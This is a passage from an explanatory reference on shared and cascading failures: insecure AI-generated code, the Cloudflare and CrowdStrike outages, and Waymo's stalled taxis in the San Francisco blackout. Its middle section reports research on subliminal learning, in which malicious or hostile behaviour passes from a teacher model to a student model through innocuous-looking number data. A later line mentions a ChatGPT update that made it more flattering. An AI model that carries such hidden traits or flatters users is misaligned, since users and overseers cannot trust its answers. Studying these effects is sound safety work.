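Generated code has many flaws besides missing access rules and invented packages. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of models. The researchers gave 32 models from seven developers 119 programming tasks that each involved a security risk, without mentioning security in the prompt. They ran all 380,800 resulting programs to check whether each one worked and whether it withstood an attack.

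Every developer's newest model in the study wrote more programs that worked and were secure than its earliest model did. For OpenAI's main models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to about 10% with GPT-5, and was 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's share barely changed, from about 31% to 28%, even though its models improved a great deal. Many programs that previously didn't work now worked securely, but others worked insecurely.

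Older studies found less progress in making AI-generated code secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Wessling in which 45% of code samples failed security tests and newer models did no better. *Broken by Default* (2026) found flaws in 48% to 62% of the code from seven models, several of which were already old.

These percentages don't measure how many real products are insecure, because researchers choose tasks where mistakes are likely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites a study of 7,703 files that were attributed to AI tools and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In Python, the language with the most problems, 12.1% of the files had at least one detectable weakness. The true share could be higher, since automatic scanners miss many weaknesses. In one test that Santos de Moura and colleagues describe, a scanner found the expected weakness in 18%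 of samples, while people found it in 74%.

Some flaws appear in code from almost every developer's models. When a program records outside text in a log, it should remove line breaks so that an attacker can't forge extra entries. Nearly all the working programs in the study failed to do this, whichever model wrote them. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) compared scripts that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini wrote for the same automation tasks. Nine of the 17 kinds of flaw identified appeared in code from all three. Another AI tool, Claude Code, reviewed the scripts, so these counts depend on how accurately it identified flaws.

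Better models can also come to share a new flaw. For one text-searching task, older models wrote a plain search, but the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the search text as a regular expression, a more powerful kind of pattern. An attacker can design a regular expression that takes an extremely long time to match. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to repeat their security checks every time they change models.

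A safe default set by a library's maintainers can matter more than the choice of model. When models wrote programs to verify a digitally signed token, 73% of the working programs in the language Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library refuses to read a token unless the programmer specifies which signing method to accept, so almost every model specified one, which the same models repeatedly failed to do in other languages.

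### Repairs that reach only new code

Supabase has also adopted a safer default. Since 30 October 2026, it no longer automatically opens new tables to outside requests. According to Abbi Labs, existing tables keep their current access until their owners change it. Closing them all would probably have broken applications that depend on that access.

Suppose that 10,000 published applications carry a flaw, the toolmaker stops producing it, and owners repair 5% of the remaining applications each month. After a year,

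10,000 × 0.95¹² ≈ 5,400

applications still have the flaw. It takes more than 13 months to repair half of them.

Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes that a neglected application is as likely to be repaired as a busy one. Suppose that half of the owners are attentive and repair 10% of their remaining applications each month, while the other half have abandoned theirs. The first month's repairs are the same, but progress then slows:

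| After the toolmaker's correction | Flawed after one year | Flawed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Owners repair 5% a month | 5,400 | 2,900 |
| Same, but the tool still adds 100 flawed applications a month | 6,300 | 4,300 |
| Half the owners repair 10% a month, half never do | 6,400 | 5,400 |

The second row is also realistic, because a fix rarely prevents every new case. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* reports that Lovable and similar services improved their default settings after the flaw became public, but that missing or badly written access rules are still the most common weakness in its scans of AI-built applications. Developers often override the safer settings.

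A toolmaker could speed up repairs by scanning its customers' published applications, contacting the owners, and offering a correction they can apply with one click. But it can't always write the correct access rule, because only the owner knows whether data such as a customer list is supposed to be public.

### Flaws inherited through training data

The products that inherit a flaw can themselves be AI models. Developers often use distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. They usually filter that output first to remove anything undesirable. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

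In the main experiment of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. In the version published in *Nature* (2026), the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

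Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and then had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models.

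The effect generally required the teacher and student to have started from the same base model. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. Teaching the first model to love owls shifts its internal parameters, which slightly changes all its output, including the numbers. If a student starts from the same parameters, a small enough training step towards that output almost always moves it partly in the teacher's direction and cannot move it in the opposite direction. This is not guaranteed for a student with different starting parameters.

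Later experiments suggest the condition is less strict, though a shared base model still makes a large difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) worked mainly with very small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the typical difference between a student and its own comparison student was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting parameters and had read their training text in a different order, 19% of students favoured the animal more than any comparison student did, and the typical difference was 0.8 points.

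Studies conflict on whether traits pass between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats led a Llama model to name cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for another copy of Qwen. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) showed that a student model could get better at counting letters by training on its teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student with a different base model didn't improve. Numbers may be unusually poor at carrying traits between families, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other work in which ordinary prose carried a trait from one family to another.

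The effect can be fragile even within one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save computing power, and not when they adjusted all the model's parameters. It also depended on the instructions given before each question. One student model named the wolf in about 50% of answers when the instructions matched those in its training, but in only 13% without any instructions. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after adjusting all the parameters of a small model, so the add-on is not always necessary.

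Correcting a teacher model does nothing for students already trained on its output, just as correcting Lovable would not add the missing rules to apps it had already built. Inherited traits may be harder to find than missing rules, because an engineer can read an access rule, but neither people nor AI classifiers could reliably spot the trait in Cloud and colleagues' data. However, traits spread easily only between models with a similar base, so a developer can reduce the risk by using a teacher from another family. The experiments were mostly about favourite animals, and none linked a fault in a commercial product to an inherited trait.

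### Many open doors, but little sign of wider harm

There is strong evidence that the flaws in the Lovable applications had a shared cause. The same tool built the applications in the same way, and Palmer identified the same missing protection in each. The cause is less certain when models from many developers write code with similar flaws, because the similarity doesn't prove that the models learned them from the same source.

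It is harder to say whether the failures coincide. The scans counted open databases, not thefts, and an open database does no harm until somebody misuses it. But one of the scans showed that one person can check 1,645 applications, and a criminal could do the same. Thefts from unconnected applications could then happen close together. Attackers often choose when to exploit a security flaw, so the independence of past failures is a poor guide to future risk.

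The evidence of wider consequences is weak. A leaked customer list harms the people on it and the business that lost it, and most of the damage is the sum of those losses. Invented packages could do more damage because programmers build packages on top of other packages. Spracklen and colleagues warn that one malicious package could spread into software whose developers never used the AI tool, which would turn a shared flaw into a cascade. Churilov reports only one confirmed case of malware, which falls far short of a cascade.

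Recovery is the most serious problem, because no company can roll back thousands of applications that it doesn't own, and some owners may not know that anything is wrong. The flaw is therefore unusually persistent, but unless it harms a market or a public service, it is a product defect shared by many owners rather than a systemic risk.

Human programmers also copy insecure code, and some of the models' mistakes probably come from human tutorials. The 27 student programs showed that people can make the same mistake without copying, so shared flaws in software are much older than AI. A fair comparison would need the rate at which people make the same mistakes in the same kind of application, which the Lovable scans don't provide. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that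 it was secure, but models have improved since then.

Even if AI tools make mistakes no more often than people, one tool can repeat its mistake across tens of thousands of applications within months, often for owners who can't check the code. The tool also gives defenders one place to stop new copies of the mistake, which they never had when the same bad example circulated among thousands of programmers. To separate the two effects, researchers could run the same scan on Supabase applications of similar age and purpose, some built by AI and some by people, and compare how many are open and how quickly their owners close them.

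## The Cloudflare outage and the analogy with cascading failure

The insecure applications could stay exposed for months without visible problems. By contrast, the flaw that hit Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 took down websites around the world within minutes, and the company removed it the same afternoon. Cloudflare runs a network of servers in hundreds of cities that sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. If these servers fail, visitors see an error page even when the website's own servers are working.

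Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* blamed "a cascading effect", and ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet traffic, also described the impact as cascading in its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025). That description is accurate for only part of the outage, and the cascading part called for different precautions from the rest.

### From a database permission to a crashed network

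Cloudflare's Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. Website owners use the scores to decide which requests to block. The model considers a list of characteristics, called features, which Cloudflare's servers read from a file. Because bot operators keep changing their methods, a database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network.

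In a post-mortem published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in the permissions on that database at 11:05 UTC. The query listed the columns of a table without specifying a database. Before the change it returned only one set of columns, but afterwards it also returned a second set with the same names, which added duplicate rows to the file.

The proxy, the program that handles each visitor's request, had room for 200 features. Cloudflare was using about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, though going from 60 features to more than 200 would mean at least tripling.) The newer version of the proxy, FL2, had no code to handle a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. The post-mortem gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the time the errors began.

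Some customers were still on the older version, FL, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. A low score means that a request probably came from a bot, so websites that used the scores to block bots also blocked real people. Websites that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

The defects were in the query and in the code that loaded the file, not in the model. FL2 crashed without producing a score, and FL returned zeros because scoring had failed, so a more accurate model would have made no difference.

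For the first few hours, engineers also wrongly suspected an attack. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that had the new permissions. The network therefore recovered and failed again at five-minute intervals, which looked more like an attack than a software fault. The company's status page, which runs on other firms' equipment, coincidentally went down too, and this strengthened the suspicion. ThousandEyes, watching from outside, attributed the intermittent failures to individual proxies loading files at different times. Cloudflare's explanation is more likely to be right, because its engineers could inspect the files.

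Once the update had reached the whole database cluster, every new file was bad. Engineers stopped producing new files, sent out an older one that worked, and restarted the proxies. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

### One bad file and a chain of dependent services

The proxy failures had a common cause, since each machine had read the bad file itself. ThousandEyes describes a common-cause failure in its example of a user whose email, project management tool and customer database all stop together, "three seemingly unrelated services with one underlying cause". The companies affected included the rival AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which had trouble at the same time for a reason unrelated to their models.

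The cascade was inside Cloudflare. Several of its products depend on others, and some failed without having read the bad file:

| What went wrong | Immediate reason | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| FL2 crashed | Each machine read the oversized file | Common cause |
| FL scored every request zero | Each machine read the oversized file | Common cause |
| Workers KV, a data store, returned errors | Its requests went through the crashed proxy | Cascade |
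| Access, which checks identities for companies' internal systems, refused most new logins | It relied on Workers KV | Cascade |
| Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard | The login page's bot check had failed | Cascade |
| The dashboard became unreliable again from 14:40 to 15:30 | A backlog of login attempts | Overload after the repair |

There is good evidence for this division. At about 13:05, engineers changed Workers KV so that its requests bypassed the proxy. Errors in Workers KV and Access then fell although the main fault was still present, as expected in a cascade when a link is cut. The change did not help websites that relied on the proxy, because they needed a good file.

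The cascade also slowed the repair. In a resilience plan published that December, Cloudflare reported that its security systems had blocked staff from tools they needed, and that some internal systems had gone down along with the network. Customers who might have switched off Bot Management could not log in to do so. Cloudflare calls these problems circular dependencies, because the tools for repairing a system need that system to be working.

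Recent research on AI often blurs the two types. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, defines a cascade as a local failure that spreads beyond its origin through dependencies, and it includes shared models among the routes. But if two power companies use the same faulty model, both can fail without anything passing between them. The review does describe this "common-mode" risk elsewhere. Its worked example, in which an AI assistant gives bad advice to a grid operator, is hypothetical, so it can't show which type is more common.

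### When the loss of one server brings down the rest

Engineers often explain cascades with a model of load redistribution, in which the survivors take over the work of a failed unit. Suppose that four servers each have a capacity of 100 and carry a load of 80, for a total of 320. If one fails, each of the other three must carry

320 ÷ 3 ≈ 107

which is more than it can handle, so all four end up failing. At a load of 70 the total is 280, each survivor carries about 93, and the other three keep running.

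In general, a group of n equally loaded servers can lose one and survive if each was using no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity, which is 75% for four servers and 90% for ten. This margin can disappear quickly if people retry after errors. In the second example, retries that add 10% to the total load would put about 103 on each survivor and bring them all down.

None of this matters when the servers fail from a shared cause. If all four servers read a file that makes them crash, they will crash whether the load is 10 or 80, and a fifth server that reads the same file will crash too. The model therefore doesn't explain why Cloudflare's proxies failed, and adding more proxies would not have prevented the outage.

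The analogy with cascading failure does help explain the trouble after 14:40. By then the file was good again, but people who had been unable to log in to the dashboard all tried at once, and many tried repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a login system can handle 100 people a minute and normally receives 60. After a 100-minute outage, it has 6,000 people waiting and spare capacity for only 40 a minute, so it needs 150 minutes to clear the backlog. Doubling its capacity cuts this to about 43 minutes. Cloudflare restored the dashboard by letting it process more requests at once.

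Load also shifted outside Cloudflare when some customers redirected visitors to their own servers, which could in principle have failed under the extra traffic. X, the social network, redirected its visitors at about 13:40, and ThousandEyes found that it then stayed available, but connections became slower. A signal from Tokyo took 112 milliseconds instead of 1.2, and one from Seattle took 8.3 instead of 4.1. X is a large company with substantial infrastructure, so we can't infer from its case how smaller companies would have managed.

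### Thresholds

Threshold models describe ways for failure to spread other than overload. They assume that a unit fails, or a person acts, once enough others have. In the best-known example, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot unprovoked, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, only the first person riots, even though the two crowds are almost identical. The size of one cascade is therefore a poor guide to the size of the next.

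Duncan Watts, another sociologist, applied the idea to networks in 2002. In his model, a unit fails when the share of failed units among those it is directly linked to reaches its threshold. A service with four suppliers and a threshold of 50% survives the loss of one supplier but not two.

Thresholds add little to the explanation of Cloudflare's internal cascade. Access failed because it could not work without Workers KV, and one could have predicted that equally well from a list of which products depend on which. Thresholds are more informative when units have partial substitutes or when people are deciding whether to leave.

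During the outage, Cloudflare's customers had to decide whether to stay or leave. The first left at about 11:48, when the company acknowledged the problem, and more followed as the outage went on. ThousandEyes suggests that each customer had its own limit on how long it would tolerate the outage, which would not depend on how many others had left. In a bank run, each departure gives others a reason to leave, and the measurements don't show that happening here.

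### Perrow's normal accidents

None of these models explains why a routine change to database permissions would stop websites from working. The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation for such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which began from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that there is no time or slack to stop a fault.

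Complexity or tight coupling alone is less dangerous than the two together. In Perrow's scheme, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but has time to correct its mistakes. Perrow calls an accident "normal" if it follows from the way the system is built, even if it seldom happens. He also warned that extra safety devices can cause accidents, because each adds a part that can interact with the rest.

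Much of the Cloudflare outage fits this pattern. The permission change was part of an effort to manage access better, the query had worked until then, and the 200-feature limit was there to protect memory. Together they stopped the proxy, and the symptoms at first led engineers to suspect an attacker. The systems were also tightly coupled. Cloudflare says its configuration system reaches 90% of its servers within seconds, a speed it values for responding quickly to threats.

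Perrow's theory explains the surprise and the confusion better than it explains the scale of the outage. So many machines failed in the same way because they had all received the same file, and a shared file would have the same effect in a very simple system.

The claim that such accidents are inevitable is also in doubt. Cloudflare now forbids the programming shortcut that made FL2 crash, and says its new coding rules would have stopped the outage before the code was released. Perrow's supporters could answer that the rules remove one dangerous combination and leave others. That may be true, but it is hard to disprove. Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control had run hazardous, tightly coupled operations for years with few serious accidents, but a supporter can always reply that the inevitable accident has not happened yet.

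Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial safety, objected in 1999 that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. Without one, anyone who knows that a system has failed can decide that it was complex and tightly coupled. A fair test would have people rate several companies' networks in advance, without knowing their outage records, and then check whether the more complex and tightly coupled networks have more or larger outages. Until somebody does that, the theory is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a way to predict failures.

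### CrowdStrike and the slow repair

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which the first part of this reference used as its example of a common cause, had a very similar defect. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new detection rule made the software check a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. The software read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

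The mismatch had been there since February. Earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never read it, and several updates went out without trouble. A program that checked new rules missed the problem because it was also built for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike acknowledged that it sent the update partly because it trusted its earlier tests and successful releases. It did not release such content in stages. As at Cloudflare, the company used AI but the AI was not at fault, since CrowdStrike's rules were separate from its machine-learning models.

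CrowdStrike withdrew the file in just over an hour, but many of the 8.5 million affected devices crashed again each time they started, before they could download a fix. Staff had to start those machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic after a similar defect. In both cases the supplier sent a small file everywhere at once, and the file did not match what a program was written to accept. The main difference was that Cloudflare owned the machines and could restart them itself. Anyone assessing an AI product that runs on customers' devices should therefore ask whether a device can still receive a repair after the product crashes it.

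Both outages are more plausibly systemic than the cases in earlier sections. Investigators traced each to a specific file, and in each, unrelated services stopped at the same time. Ryan Polk of the Internet Society, a non-profit, told Computer Weekly that traffic has become more concentrated in a few delivery networks since 2020, making them possible single points of failure. But Cloudflare's customers lost service for only hours, some had a substitute, and the published accounts don't measure harm beyond their combined losses. The CrowdStrike outage is a stronger example because recovery was much slower.

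### The kill switch that stopped more websites

After the November outage, one of Cloudflare's first promises was to add more kill switches, which are controls that turn off a faulty feature everywhere at once. A kill switch then caused the company's next outage, on 5 December 2025.

Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its engineers noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the change. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch, which took effect across the whole network within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

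Engineers had used kill switches many times, but never on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the rule's results, found none, and returned errors. The defect had gone unnoticed for years. About 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles failed for 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. TechInformed reported that Anthropic's Claude.ai and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase were unavailable.

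A kill switch has to be fast to be useful, so it usually bypasses the gradual release that would reveal a mistake in it. Companies that plan to switch off a misbehaving AI model across all their products face the same problem. They can reduce the risk by practising the switch-off before an emergency, on each kind of feature they might have to disable.

FL2, which Cloudflare had written in a different programming language, handled the December change without error. One proxy had therefore crashed in November and the other in December. Advocates of N-version programming hope for this kind of difference, but Cloudflare sent each customer's traffic through only one of the proxies, rather than running both on each request and comparing the results. Having two versions limited the number of customers affected in December, but did not protect those on the version that failed.

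### Releasing configuration in stages

Before these outages, Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and rolled it back automatically if something went wrong. It did not take these precautions with configuration, the settings and data files that determine how the software behaves, and both outages resulted from configuration changes.

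This gap is common. Gergely's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* lists similar failures at Meta, Google and other companies. Datadog, a monitoring company, ran its systems with three cloud providers, but this gave it little protection in 2023, when its machines all installed an operating system update in the same period. The resulting outage cost it $5 million.

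Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that it had completed a programme of repairs. The most important was a tool called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually, watches for problems and reverses the change automatically. A server that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the last good one. If it has none, it either lets traffic through without the usual check or stops it, depending on what Cloudflare has chosen in advance for that product. For Bot Management, it lets traffic through.

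Staged release can greatly reduce the damage. Suppose a company sends a file to 1% of its machines and waits five minutes before going further. If the file crashes them and monitoring detects the problem, the company loses 1% of its service for five minutes. Losing the whole service for three hours would be 3,600 times as much disruption.

Gergely points out that staging slows every release and takes a lot of work to build, so it may not be worthwhile for a small company. If each bot-detection file needs ten minutes to reach the whole network and a new one appears every five minutes, several versions will be in use at once. New defences also take longer to reach everyone, which gives attackers more time. Letting traffic through after a failure is right for most websites, but then anyone who can corrupt the file can switch off the filter.

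Releasing a change to a small group first also only catches problems that the monitors measure. A crash is easy to detect, but the older proxy's bot scores of zero might have been mistaken for a surge in bot traffic. OpenAI first gave a small group an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, then released it widely because users in the trial seemed to like it.

### Evidence that the repairs worked

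Cloudflare says that if the November file went out again today, the system would detect the failure after it affected only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, since the fault was immediate and obvious, but the company has not published a test. The strongest evidence would come from engineers deliberately releasing an oversized file to a few machines and reporting how far it spreads. Figures on how often Snapstone has stopped a real release would also help.

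An outage during the programme offers mixed evidence. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers had automated the removal of addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. The new software requested the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion but left blank the setting meant to limit the request to those blocks. The server therefore returned every customer-owned block, and the software began deleting them.

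The program withdrew the blocks gradually, and engineers stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306. At that pace, it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all. The slow pace gave people time to intervene, but no automatic safeguard stopped the program. Repairs took until 23:03, more than four hours after engineers stopped the withdrawals, because the planned fast-rollback system was not ready.

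Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that the faulty program was part of the effort to improve reliability. Perrow would have expected this kind of failure. But doing risky work by hand also causes accidents, so one failed improvement doesn't show that the effort made Cloudflare less safe overall.

Cloudflare's other changes are harder to judge. It addressed the circular dependencies directly by creating emergency access routes for 18 important internal services, which more than 200 staff practised using in April 2026. It also has AI tools check all its code against a common set of engineering rules. The tools should catch known mistakes more consistently than human reviewers do, but a type of mistake they overlook could pass in every team's code.

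The record since May does not show whether the repairs work. In mid-August, Cloudflare's list of post-mortems included no newer outage, but it also omitted the one from February. According to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Oct 23, 2026* (2026), a disruption in North America on 23 October came from an outside connectivity provider, so it did not test the new controls.

Even seven months without an outage would be weak evidence that Cloudflare has become more reliable. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the last outage to stop most of the network's core traffic had been in 2019. If such outages happen about once every six years, the chance of seven months without one is about 91%, even if the company has changed nothing.

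## Waymo's stalled cars in the San Francisco blackout

After Cloudflare repaired its network, so many people tried to log in at once that its dashboard failed again. A month later, during the San Francisco blackout, driverless taxis stopped in the streets after many of them requested help at the same time. Their operator, Alphabet's Waymo, ran about 1,000 taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The taxis shared the same driving software, which did not crash.

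### What happened on 20 December 2025

That Saturday, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, as Fortune reported, and traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the car can safely go, and the car stays stopped until the worker answers.

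Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first detailed account, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked, and the resulting backlog left some cars stopped in already crowded streets.

At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, in a filing to the regulator, Waymo (2026) disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described more than 1,500 stalled taxis,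 but that is the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once.

The city's transport agency filed its own evidence on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars mostly cope |
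| 14:20 | Firefighters reaching the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts bringing cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
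| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time |

The car at the substation had stopped almost three hours before the surge, so the backlog can't explain every blocked street.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stalled Waymo car blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, and one of the transit vehicles was 41 minutes late. The city warns that its counts are probably low because busy staff had little time to write reports. It also had trouble separating the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

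### A safeguard that works for one car at a time

For a single car, asking for confirmation means only a short wait for the passenger and may prevent a crash. Waymo introduced this precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller, and says it worked well in smaller outages. By March 2026 the company had about 70 remote operators for roughly 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). One operator for every 43 cars can be enough if the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once.

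Suppose that the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 a minute they keep up, and they still keep up if requests rise by 10%. But if 90 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait

600 ÷ 60 = 10 minutes

After 40 minutes, a new request will wait 20 minutes. Even if new requests then fall to 40 a minute, the staff need an hour to clear the backlog of 1,200. This is one reason streets could stay blocked after Waymo suspended its service.

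These numbers are invented, and 600 waiting cars would be nearly three-quarters of those in the area. A real queue would also grow more slowly as it got longer, because waiting cars don't reach more dark signals. But the example shows why the fleet could cope for hours and then jam. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo manager described much the same sequence at a city hearing in March 2026.

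Delays can also cause further delays. If remote workers take 25% longer to assess a crowded junction, the same staff can answer only 48 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, 840 requests are waiting instead of 600, and the newest will wait 17.5 minutes.

The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled taxis were blocking others. If five taxis are stuck in a line, clearing the last one to go doesn't help until the first has moved. Smith suggested that managing the queue poorly could have made the delays even longer than a shortage of staff would. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, gave the regulator a photograph of at least ten Waymo cars lined up on one street.

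The failure therefore combined several patterns from earlier sections. The blackout was a common cause that led all the cars to request help, and their requests overloaded a service they shared. Stationary cars then blocked others in a small cascade.

A second shared safeguard, Waymo's hotline, was also overloaded. Police, firefighters and ambulance crews can call it when a Waymo car is in their way. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times that day and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the city, dispatchers had a similar problem on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls without an effective response and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

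Nobody outside Waymo can fully check its explanation. The taxi drivers' group points out that the company did not disclose how many requests the cars sent, how long the answers took, or how many cars stalled at junctions while waiting. Several experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on, which fits slow answers somewhat better than lost connections, but the cars might also have driven on once a lost connection returned.

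### Was anything broken?

In 2004, Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the experiment with 27 missile-defence programs, proposed a theory of accidents that suits this case, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Leveson starts with the conditions that keep a system safe, for example that taxis must not block ambulances, and asks who was supposed to enforce them. Traditional investigations instead look for the part that broke and trace the events that followed.

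Her answer usually involves several levels of control. Software controls the car, operators supervise the software, managers set rules for operators, and regulators set rules for companies. She calls the system socio-technical because its controllers include people and organisations as well as machines. Each controller gives instructions to the level below, gets information back, and acts on its model of the situation. Even if every component works as designed, an accident can happen when an instruction is missing, wrong or late, or when a controller's model is out of date.

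In San Francisco, Waymo's remote workers answered too late, and the managers above them had outdated information. Waymo told the city's hearing that its policy was to let passengers finish their trips and that the power company's estimates of when electricity would return had been too optimistic. City dispatchers saw the blocked streets but could not reach anyone able to clear them. The mayor then phoned Waymo's chief executive. State regulators had not yet required the tested emergency plans that the city now wants.

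Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. The timeline partly supports him. Waymo did not suspend service until almost an hour after the surge began, and the ambulance got stuck during that time.

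But Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about the wider outage, which they previously could not use. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there can then cross dark junctions without asking remote staff, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Koopman is right that the code did not malfunction, since it did what its designers intended. But the design still contributed to the stalls, and it would have hindered managers who were more alert.

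Smith identified this weakness before Waymo had explained anything. He speculated that the jams may be difficult to untangle if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. For the same reason, testing cars one by one would have missed the problem, because a single car that waits for help at a dark signal passes the test. The failure appears only when testers run hundreds of cars with a realistic number of staff to help them.

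STAMP can accommodate both explanations, but this is also its weakness, because after any accident somebody can name a controller who might have prevented it. A critic could also say that a component did fail, since the remote-assistance service ran out of capacity. That description suggests hiring more staff, while describing the problem as poor control also raises the question of why the cars needed so much help. Unlike Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which treats some failures as inevitable, Leveson's implies that better control could have prevented this one.

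Some of the requests that cars no longer send under the new arrangement might have concerned real hazards, such as a driver speeding through the junction. When Waymo marks a region, it relaxes the precaution for every car there at once. That is sensible if the cars cross dark junctions well, as they usually did on 20 December, but any mistake in the crossing software would then affect all of them without a human check.

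### Why a good safety record does not measure this risk

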